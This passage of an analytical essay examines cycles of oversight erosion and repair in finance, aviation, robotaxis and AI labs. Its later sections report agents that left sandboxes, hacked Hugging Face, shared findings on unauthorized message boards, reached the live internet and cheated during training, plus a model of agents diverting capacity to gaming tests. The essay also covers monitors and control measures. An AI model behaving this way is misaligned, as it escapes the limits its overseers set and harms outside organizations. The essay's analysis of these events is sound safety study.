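The Swedish banking crisis of the 1990s fits Dagher's pattern least well. Sweden had lifted old banking restrictions before the crisis, but its supervision did not weaken, and the response afterwards was milder than elsewhere. Dagher suggests that strong institutions and low corruption may have protected Sweden. A larger limitation, as with the bridges, is that every boom in his ten cases ended in a crash.

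It is also unclear how much of this loosening was erosion. Coffee concedes that rushed laws can go too far. A 2002 law made smaller companies pay for expensive checks of their accounting controls, and the $50 billion threshold in Dodd-Frank was probably too low, though he thinks $250 billion may be too high. Dagher points out that if voters and politicians sincerely believe during a boom that finance has become safer, relaxing costly rules may be a reasonable response, even if the belief is wrong. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) offers a less forgiving explanation. In its model, competent politicians facing a polarized electorate may take risks with regulation to send voters a signal, and the resulting cycle is inefficient even given what people knew at the time.

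The stricter banking rules adopted after the 2008 crisis may not have made banks safer. Oxford Law Blogs (2020) reported that a global measure of the risk of a general banking collapse was higher than in 2008, and that Natasha Sarin and Larry Summers had found no material effect of the reforms on important measures of bank risk-taking. *Regulation, financial crises, and liberalization traps* (Marchionne, Pisicoli and Fratianni, 2021) analysed 138 countries from 1996 to 2017 and found that the probability of a crisis rose as regulation went from loose to moderate and fell as it went from moderate to strict. A government that loosens strict rules halfway could therefore face the highest risk of a crisis, as could one that responds to a crisis by tightening very loose rules only halfway.

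Finance therefore has the clearest record of rules being tightened and loosened, but the evidence on how the underlying danger changed is much less certain. Dagher did find, in survey data from several countries between 2001 and 2011, that governments tightened banking rules more when the crisis had cost the public more money.

### Aviation and the 737 MAX

Commercial aviation has had thousands of accidents and kept getting safer. The longest record, Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), begins in 1959. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, uses Boeing's data to put the fatal accident rate at more than 35 per million departures in 1959 and below five in 1969. It gives a rate of 0.29 for 2006 to 2015. The airlines' trade body, IATA (2026), counts one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025.

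| Period | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|
| 1959 | More than 35 |
| 1969 | Less than 5 |
| 2006–2015 | 0.29 |
| 2021–2025 | 0.18 |

IATA's figure includes propeller aircraft, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others, but the difference is tiny compared with the fall of more than 99%. Rates for single years are less reliable. AviationPros' *Global Air Travel Last Year* reported one fatal accident in 21.6 million jet flights in 2021, whereas IATA counted seven in 2024 and eight in 2025. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* warns against reading too much into one year for this reason.

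Aviation could hardly have reached a rate this low if it had repeatedly lost what it learned from its accidents. Of the four courses that oversight can take, its record looks most like a series of lasting steps. Airbus gives much of the credit to the technology that arrives with each new generation of aircraft, and repairs built into equipment tend to last. The industry also gets far more information than NASA did from the shuttle, which flew 113 times in more than two decades. Aviation operates nearly 40 million flights a year and had 51 accidents of all kinds in 2025, and crews also report incidents before anyone is hurt.

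A falling average can still hide erosion at one company. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the model. INSEAD Knowledge's *Can We Stop Giants From Failing Us?* attributes the disasters to the confidence trap between Boeing and its American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Both crashes centred on a flight-control system that Boeing had designed and certified itself. According to this account, Boeing kept modifying the system in small steps without FAA oversight, and drifted away from safety standards in other ways too.

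Restoring oversight did not prevent another visible failure. In early 2024, less than five years after the grounding, a door panel blew out of a 737 MAX in mid-air. The FAA limited Boeing's production, which INSEAD Knowledge calls little more than a slap on the wrist. The article argues that Boeing was too important for the government to let fail, as one of only two major airliner manufacturers and a military supplier. It says Boeing's executives could therefore take risks without expecting to bear the full consequences.

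This is plausible, but it is the weakest evidence of erosion in the four histories. The article is a short summary of research by people who were looking for a confidence trap, and it contains no figures on Boeing's inspections, engineering staff or FAA supervision before the crashes. A detached panel is also a different kind of fault from a badly designed control system. The two failures may share a cause in Boeing's management, or they may be unrelated, since Boeing builds many aircraft. Records showing that inspections had become less thorough before both failures would make a shared cause more likely.

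The industry's accident rate can't provide that evidence. At nearly 40 million flights a year, two fatal crashes in five years raise the average rate by about 0.01 per million flights. A manufacturer could become considerably less safe while the figures for aviation as a whole kept improving.

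## AI oversight before and after incidents, 2017 to 2026

Inspection records might have settled whether Boeing's checks weakened before the 737 MAX crashes. Oversight of driverless cars is easier to measure, because anyone can count the people assigned to watch the road. The companies that develop the most capable AI models have no equally simple measure of oversight, but in 2026 two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, had a series of incidents and published accounts of what they changed afterwards.

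### Uber's second operator

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two employees in each of its self-driving test cars. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other watched the computer's output and recorded anything unusual. Uber then removed the second employee. On 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognized her as a pedestrian. Uber disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, leaving the operator to brake in an emergency. The operator was distracted by her phone and looked back at the road about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

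Uber dropped the second operator because a new screen made it easier to record events, so one person could do both jobs. The second operator had also helped keep watch, and the investigators concluded that removing that person placed more demands on the remaining operator and took away a safeguard against complacency. Uber filmed its operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. This is a clear case of erosion because the company removed the second operator while making little effort to find out whether people stayed alert on their own.

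Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash. It resumed in Pittsburgh in December 2018, at low speeds, with two operators in each car, Volvo's emergency braking switched on and live monitoring of the operators' attention. These safeguards went beyond the ones Uber had removed. Two years later it agreed to sell its self-driving business to a competitor, Aurora, so nobody knows whether it would have dropped the second operator again after a few quiet years.

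### Cars with nobody at the wheel

By 2022 Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was carrying passengers in San Francisco with no employee in the car. In August 2023 California's regulators allowed it to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated.

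On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A person at the wheel would probably have realized someone was under the car. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon took its driverless cars off the road in every city.

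Cruise returned to the road in 2024, starting in Phoenix. Employees first drove the cars by hand and later sat at the wheel while the computer drove. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, and Cruise never resumed its driverless service.

Cruise is a weaker example of erosion than Uber. It had removed its drivers in stages, with permits that regulators granted after supervised testing. Its fleet was also growing, and a fault too rare to appear in a few dozen cars is much more likely to appear in several hundred. The danger to the public could therefore have grown even if each car was as safe as before.

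After each accident, the company involved put people back in its cars, but there was little lasting effect on its competitors. Some of them briefly suspended testing after the Tempe crash. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and kept expanding while Cruise was off the road. Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began running some cars without one. Staff in remote centres still help driverless cars in difficulty, but they don't watch every car constantly.

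Across the sector, the number of people in the car fell from two to none in less than ten years. This drop doesn't by itself show that the safety margin shrank. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, compared its driverless cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles and found that the driverless cars had far fewer serious-injury crashes per mile. If that's right, Waymo had good grounds for removing its drivers. The comparison provides much weaker evidence about deaths, because at the American average of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in less than one death over the same distance.

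### What the laboratories had promised

AI laboratories supervise their models largely with software, and outsiders see little of this supervision. The most clearly dated evidence for the period before mid-2026 is in the laboratories' written policies. These record what a company has promised, which may differ from what its staff do.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. It removed this pledge in a new version of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published risk reports and plans for improving safety.

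Dropping the pledge was arguably erosion. Anthropic's lead over its competitors has nothing to do with how dangerous its models are, so the same reasoning would have led it to drop the pledge even if the models had been ten times as dangerous. But the pledge only constrained a possible future decision. Dropping it did not end any monitoring or tests, and a promise that the company would have broken under pressure offered little protection.

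OpenAI's written rules weakened in some respects but not in all. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two levels of dangerous capability. Models at the High level, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, needed safeguards before release. Models at the Critical level, which could open new routes, also needed safeguards during development. The same update moved the risk of AI persuasion out of the framework and left it to other company policies.

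OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, an isolated computer environment for running a model's actions. A newer model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. An unchanged sandbox that was good enough for the older models therefore gave a smaller safety margin with the newer one. Bridge designers had a similar problem when they lengthened a proven design, although they knew they had changed the bridge.

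### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026 (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). They were supposed to be taking a test of their hacking skills inside a sandbox with no internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a security alert in June.

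| Date | What happened | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The news did not reach the people who led the response in July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an internal service to fail | The security team fixed known weaknesses and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed |
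| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the evaluations and traced the link to Hugging Face |

The first three rows are near misses. Each gave somebody at OpenAI evidence that the sandbox was not working as intended, but nobody connected them. The team that repaired the service on 5 July treated the problem as a security fault in one piece of software. It did not know that agents meant to work separately had been sharing discoveries for weeks. By 8 July the agents had built another message board and regained access to the internet.

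OpenAI admits that some of the early signs should have led to a faster response, though this is easier to see in hindsight. In June, the on-call staff had to choose between stopping the evaluation, which had an immediate downside, and letting it continue, which had done no obvious harm so far. People under production pressure tend to let work continue in such cases.

OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do, so it ran the test without protections that its customers' versions have. It later found that adding the instructions and software of its public product could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The company also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations.

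OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because during its investigation the company improved the monitor's ability to recognize the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. The monitor was therefore partly tested on behaviour it had been improved to detect. An alert would also have helped only if the response had been better than the one in June.

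None of these accounts describes OpenAI switching off monitors that had once covered such tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its main training runs, because it considered these the riskiest. Uber removed a check, while OpenAI seems not to have extended one as its models became better at hacking, but either can reduce the safety margin. Whether that counts as erosion depends on what people could have known, and after late May someone at OpenAI knew enough to ask for more checks.

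### The first round of repairs

OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then decided job by job what else could resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, and OpenAI thought this training had rewarded some of the cheating that preceded the break-in. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

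The pause was narrower than some headlines suggested. OpenAI said in September that some research had continued under stricter controls. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest run started on 28 August, two days after the company published its report on the incident.

The monitoring changed more. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

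This last rule reverses the burden of proof. In June the evaluation continued because staff had not seen a reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a serious alert stops the work unless staff can show that it is harmless, which is close to how Polidoro described drug companies after a serious error. The decision also depends less on how anxious the people on duty are, though they still have to follow the rule.

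OpenAI applied the new monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. For Astra, a more powerful model then in development, it covered every use in which the model had tools. The company estimated that monitoring would take roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the share varies widely between jobs. Fortune (2026) quoted estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing used to investigate the break-in. That was a one-time expense, while the monitoring has to be paid for as long as it runs.

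OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the incident had underlined how urgent they were. The other reason was Astra. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that the model might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and since 2025 its framework had called for safeguards during development at that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was already slowing its testing while it improved security.

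The order of events partly separates the effects of the break-in from those of the Astra decision. OpenAI halted the riskiest research jobs immediately after the break-in and before its decision about Astra, so the break-in clearly caused the halt. Either or both could have led to the later measures. A source told Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the incident had started a wider change in how laboratories thought about developing their models safely. An unnamed source is modest evidence, but OpenAI's own responses support this account. Within a few weeks, it had made little more than a local repair after three near misses, but had paused training after a break-in at another company.

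### Anthropic's narrower pause

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had taken unauthorized actions during security tests. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported that the models had broken into three organizations during evaluations that Anthropic had set up wrongly, some as early as April.

In mid-August, OpenAI and Anthropic still seemed to be diverging on the need for a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with a 186-page report in which Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the report's safeguards. Two weeks later it emerged that Anthropic had paused some work too. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it had stopped outside evaluations of the hacking skills of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended the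 training exercises it considered riskiest for several weeks.

By 1 September most of this training had resumed, but some exercises remained paused pending a manual review or better monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also built a monitoring tool similar to OpenAI's.

Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause only six months earlier, so the pledge was evidently not necessary for a pause of this kind. But these pauses were short and limited, and Anthropic chose them after incidents had happened. The pledge could still be useful in the harder case it was meant for, in which a company would have to hold back a whole generation of models because its safeguards were not ready, perhaps before anything had gone wrong and while competitors carried on.

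### The September escape

OpenAI's second pause had a simpler cause. On 20 September, an agent in training that was meant to search a stored copy of the web got onto the live internet and used a public chatbot. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case (a structured, evidence-backed argument that an activity is acceptably safe) had assumed the model could not reach the internet. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools.

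NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, but OpenAI's statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives 20 September. The later date fits Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026), which on 26 September placed the escape on the previous weekend, since 20 September was a Sunday. It also fits Asianet Newsable's report of an 11-day pause, because the company resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after 20 September.

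The escape came ten weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face and just over three weeks after OpenAI had started its largest training run. The available accounts suggest that the earlier repair was incomplete, not that oversight had eroded again. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that after July the company had reduced its training systems' connections to the outside world but kept some for purposes such as recording results and checking identities. When it set its own agents to attack these services during the second pause, they found weaknesses in almost every one. OpenAI had overestimated its new defences but, as far as anyone has reported, had not relaxed them.

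OpenAI's response was broader and quicker in September than in July. In July, it began stopping the evaluations eight days after the agents' intrusion began. In September, it stopped the affected run and, within days, all similar work. It tightened its controls further even though the second incident was much smaller and did less harm. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed.

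During the same weeks, OpenAI shelved the release of a new model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. This differs from the training pauses because the reported reason was a poor test result, not harm to anyone outside the company.

After resuming training, OpenAI said it would train its most capable models without access to the live internet. The models practise searching and using websites in a stored copy of part of the web, which OpenAI calls an offline world. The agent had escaped from this same arrangement on 20 September, and OpenAI has since strengthened the barriers around it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that an earlier review by outside evaluators had found further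 weaknesses, and that the evaluators had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

### What has lasted so far

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the training rules still in place at the company, including isolation from the live internet, wider monitoring and safety cases. GPT-6.1 Astra was still unreleased. The table shows the main changes at both companies after the July incidents.

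| Measure | What it replaced | When it came | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: halt to the riskiest research jobs | Normal research | July | Lifted job by job |
| OpenAI: two-week training pause | Planned training of models for release | Announced 18 August | Over |
| OpenAI: hold on the largest training run | An earlier start | Announced 18 August | Lifted 28 August |
| OpenAI: monitoring of all training and tests with tools for its stronger models | Monitoring of internal use and main training runs | August | In force on 18 November |
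| OpenAI: tighter isolation, with some outside connections kept | Shared services with wider access | July and August | OpenAI has since tightened it further |
| Anthropic: halt to tests of hacking skills | Normal testing | After the incidents disclosed in July | Its own tests soon resumed |
| Anthropic: pause in the riskiest training exercises | Normal training | After the incidents disclosed in July | Mostly lifted by 1 September |
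| OpenAI: pause in all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Normal work under the August rules | Late September | Training resumed 1 October |
| OpenAI: safety cases for training | Rules based mainly on a model's capabilities | In use by 20 September | In use, still under development |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra held back | A release in October | Reported 28 September | Unreleased on 18 November |
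| OpenAI: no live internet during training | Training with some outside connections | Announced 23 October | In force on 18 November |
| OpenAI: central control for stopping research jobs | Separate arrangements in each job | Described 18 November | In place |

The training pauses have ended as planned, so the remaining measures matter more. Some need more continuing effort than others.

The central stop control should be among the more durable safeguards. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology site's summary of the November document, it can stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of receiving the order. OpenAI built it into the systems that run the models, so researchers don't have to include a working shutdown in every new experiment. A person or an automated rule still has to give the order.

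Monitoring is more exposed to production pressure because anyone who needs processors can see what else the 20% could be used for. If that figure fell, an outsider would need to know what share of planted violations the monitors still caught, and whether OpenAI had exempted any jobs, to tell whether oversight had eroded or monitoring had become more efficient.

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company will keep the models offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", without saying what would count as better. Ending the isolation rule once it is no longer needed is reasonable in principle, but without a specific test, a few months without incidents could be enough to satisfy the condition. The rule also applies only to training. Once OpenAI's employees start using a new model internally, it may have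 access to the wider internet, the company's messages and its code.

The safety cases are the least settled. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published a week after the September escape, says that no advanced reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. But it also calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The September escape was a recent example, because the argument for that run rested on an assumption that turned out to be false.

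Almost all the evidence on whether these measures still work comes from the company that adopted them. The evidence in the Uber and Cruise cases is stronger because government investigators and regulators could demand records. OpenAI has begun giving outsiders more access, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names four organizations that will assess OpenAI's models and safeguards.

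### How far the record fits a cycle

The idea of a cycle rests on three claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first, that safety margins eroded before the failures, is well supported at Uber and doubtful at Cruise. Anthropic weakened a pledge, but no public evidence links this to its incidents in July. Some of those incidents dated back to April and came from badly configured tests, which the old pledge would not have prevented.

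The margin at OpenAI probably shrank in the first half of 2026, mainly because the models became more persistent and better at finding weaknesses while the checks on its tests stayed much the same. This kind of erosion happens faster than in most of the older cases. NASA lost its safety staff over several years, whereas a new model can make a sandbox inadequate on the day somebody first runs it. A laboratory's margin could therefore shrink even if it kept every check it has.

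The second claim, that visible failures led to stronger oversight, has the best support. Uber brought back its second operator, Cruise brought back its drivers, and OpenAI twice stopped training after its agents got out. "Restoration" doesn't quite describe OpenAI's response, because several of its measures were new and took its protection beyond the earlier level. The evidence so far fits a lasting increase in oversight as well as it fits the rising part of a cycle. OpenAI may also have been adding checks to keep up with its own models, in which case its safety margin would have stayed the same or even fallen despite the added checks.

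There is no good evidence yet for the third claim, that the restored margins are eroding again. Uber and Cruise left the business too early to provide any. At the laboratories, the Hugging Face break-in happened less than five months before the beginning of December, and OpenAI's current rules are newer still. By comparison, NASA didn't announce its first cuts until almost three years after the shuttle returned to flight. In the invented reset model, where the hazard rate doubles every two years, it would be only about 6% higher two months after a repair. Outsiders couldn't detect a change that small, and would notice erosion only if AI companies relaxed several times as fast.

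The number of reported incidents also cannot show on its own whether oversight has improved. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and California's lawsuit against the company refers to 80 incidents. These totals became known partly because OpenAI reviewed its records after July. A laboratory that searches more thoroughly will find more incidents, so the count may rise as oversight improves or fall because people have stopped looking.

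Decisions made during quiet periods would be better evidence. If OpenAI again gave its models live internet access during training, it would matter whether the company had first shown that its monitors catch escapes or had instead pointed to the months without one. Other useful evidence would include exemptions from monitoring, cases where staff let work continue after a serious alert had gone unresolved for 30 minutes, and a decision to run a much more capable model in the same sandbox without retesting the sandbox.

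Some changes in oversight don't fit the pattern of failure and repair. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, says Anthropic had decided to delay the first stage of training for its new advanced models by six weeks. Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. If so, the company chose to slow down without waiting for an accident, though the only public evidence for its reason is its own statement. According to the same report, OpenAI complained that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards.

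## Whether AI incidents would restore oversight under competition

As OpenAI's complaint about its rivals suggests, a company may be unable to bear the competitive disadvantage of restoring oversight while others carry on as before. Efforts to restore oversight can also fail at the outset if the people in charge don't see the incident as evidence of a larger danger.

### How an incident becomes a warning

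A warning shot is a limited AI failure that could prompt action before a much larger one. Many people who work on AI policy expect such a failure to persuade politicians where argument has not. The dangers that worry them most are abstract and have no precedent, but an accident would give people something concrete to react to. It would also show worried people that others were worried too. A common example is the Chernobyl reactor explosion of April 1986. Within about five months, governments had agreed on two binding treaties, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them.

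Sceptics answer that calling an incident a warning shot is a matter of interpretation. By definition, nothing terrible happened, so one person can say that it was close and another that the danger was exaggerated. People who promise to take the risk seriously after a real warning shot have usually not said what would count as one. Early AI failures are also likely to look clumsy. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users, and many people found this funny because it could not carry out the threats. Microsoft changed the product, and people got used to stories about strange chatbots.

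A little probability theory shows how reasonable people can disagree about the same event. Suppose that two officials each think there is a 10% chance that AI agents will escape control on a large scale within a few years. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can be written as

new odds = old odds × P(incident | danger) / P(incident | no danger).

Suppose two officials both start with odds of 1 to 9 that the danger is real, a probability of 10%. The first thinks an incident like the Hugging Face break-in is four times as likely if the danger is real, so her odds become 4 to 9, or about 31%. The second thinks it is 1.1 times as likely, because careless testing would produce such incidents anyway, so his probability rises only to 11%. They already disagreed about how much evidence an incident like this would provide, and the incident itself can't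 settle that.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that an accident would help only people who already know what it means, can recognize it quickly and have some idea of what to do next. They imagine an AI system that controls hospital equipment and kills several thousand patients in intensive care. The news would come from one hospital at a time, and the early explanations would be a power cut or a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the true cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story, and the next such event would seem less shocking. Preparing people to respond to an accident takes the same work as persuading them without one, so the campaigners see no reason to wait. They also find it callous to hope for a disaster.

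Few people who expect AI accidents to restore oversight think that accidents persuade the public automatically. Their better argument is that attention comes in bursts, as Kingdon's account of reform suggests, and that campaigners can use the time in between to draft proposals and get to know officials. Accidents can also be useful whatever the public thinks, because engineers can study a real failure in detail, as air accident investigators do, and learn things that theory alone would not have taught them. But people may overreact. They seem to tolerate deaths caused by driverless cars much less than deaths caused by human drivers, so the restored checks could do more harm than good.

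### Conditions for a useful warning

Analysts who have tried to list the conditions for a successful warning shot broadly agree on them. The event has to come early enough for people to act on it. It should be sudden, striking and more serious than people expected, or they will get used to each small step. People have to attribute it to AI and turn against the risky activity because of it, and somebody needs to have a workable response ready.

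Even a very large disaster might not restore oversight of AI. If someone used AI to design a virus, investigators might never establish where it came from, let alone what part AI had played. Governments would also want AI's help in developing a vaccine. AI's role in a cyberattack on a power grid might be easier to prove, but the obvious response would be to buy more AI for defence.

The nuclear record suggests that severity alone isn't enough to restore oversight. Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, and nobody could seriously dispute its source. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had experts who could draft a treaty. The 2011 accident at Fukushima received the same top severity rating, but it led only to a non-binding international action plan. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 came two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer.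 But they had first described the threat in 1974, and by the time governments acted, the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes for the gases responsible. Analysts chose these famous cases afterwards, so the cases are more useful for suggesting conditions than for testing them.

By August 2026 some people concerned about AI were arguing that restoring oversight would not require a catastrophe. Public concern had grown quickly since the start of the year, and job losses might create pressure for action. Smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in were drawing attention, as was *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI company employees about the pace of development. They also argued that politicians could wait for most kinds of accident because their own lives were not at stake, whereas an AI catastrophe might kill them too. As a precedent for acting early, they cited nuclear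 weapons, whose power governments had grasped before anyone detonated one.

The nuclear comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because leaders who come to see AI as extremely powerful may decide that they must have it first. The governments that understood the bomb earliest tried to build it. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament but could not agree on terms.

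### Political reactions after July 2026

The Hugging Face break-in met some of the conditions unusually well. OpenAI itself said that AI was responsible, which left little doubt. But the break-in affected a company's computers, and most people would not have noticed any effect on their own lives.

The most prominent response from inside the industry was *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match that commitment. Neither company could carry out the other two proposals alone. According to ETV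 Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes an agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, a much wider group than the two laboratories at the centre of that summer's incidents. The accord is voluntary, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

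Some measures that look like responses to the break-in began before it. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that New York had settled the terms of its law on the most capable models by April. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, had started its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident.

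| Response in 2026 | Connection with the July incidents | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, final by April | None, since it came first | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, confirmed 30 September | Began before OpenAI's disclosure | Could lead to enforcement |
| Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI, September | Direct | None by itself |
| Promises to admit outside evaluators, September | Probable, among other causes | None |
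| US–China channel for AI incidents, announced 25 September | Possible | An agreement to communicate |
| White House accord, 29 September | Probable, among other causes | None |

The responses most clearly connected to the incidents were mostly inquiries and promises, while the new statute was already underway. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a partial exception because a court can compel a company to change its conduct, but a judgment against OpenAI would not directly bind its competitors.

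The argument that attention could grow without a catastrophe has held up fairly well. Within about two months of the break-in, the heads of two leading laboratories were publicly supporting a slower pace. It is hard to say how much the incidents contributed, because models were also improving quickly. Amodei also wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, was starting to happen across the industry, so he might have made a similar proposal even if no agent had escaped. And attention had produced few obligations that would still bind the laboratories if they changed their minds, so competition could still undo the repairs.

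### A loss that makes AI scarcer

A disaster could also reduce risk even if no one learned anything from it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which this happens. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

Each firm in the model owns an amount of AI capacity, A, and delegates it to an AI agent. The agent uses some of the capacity for the firm's work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorized task, such as passing a test without solving the problem the test was for. It chooses b to maximize

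m × Π(A − b) + f(b),

where Π is the firm's profit from useful work, f(b) is the score the agent gets from the unauthorized task, and m is the share of profit that people expect to keep after allowing for a common loss. A common loss is an event that destroys part of the whole economy's output. Its probability, q, rises with the total amount of diversion, X, across all firms:

q = 1 − e^(−ξX),

where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is.

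Market prices discourage diversion in this model. When agents divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which gives the agent more reason to do useful work because it places some weight on profit. But a higher risk of a common loss makes diversion relatively more attractive, because a loss would reduce profits without affecting the agent's score.

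Pinter then extended the model over time, with households saving a constant share of their income to buy the next period's AI capacity. In the example, a common loss destroys 20% of income. Households then have 20% less to invest, so AI capacity in the next period is 20% lower and the probability of another loss drops from 4.88% to 2.97%.

The formula for q lets us split this fall into two roughly equal parts. If agents had kept diverting the same share of a smaller stock, X would have fallen by 20% and the probability of a loss would have been about 3.9%. The remaining fall, to 2.97%, occurs because useful AI has become scarcer and therefore more rewarding, so agents divert only about three-quarters of the share of their capacity that they diverted before.

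Nobody in the example adds a check or learns about the cause of the disaster. If no further loss occurs, saving gradually rebuilds the stock of AI, and diversion and risk rise again towards their old levels. Someone who saw only the risk fall and then rise might think that people had learned from the accident and then forgotten. The usual remedies for forgetting, such as reminders and durable rules, would address forgetting that had not occurred.

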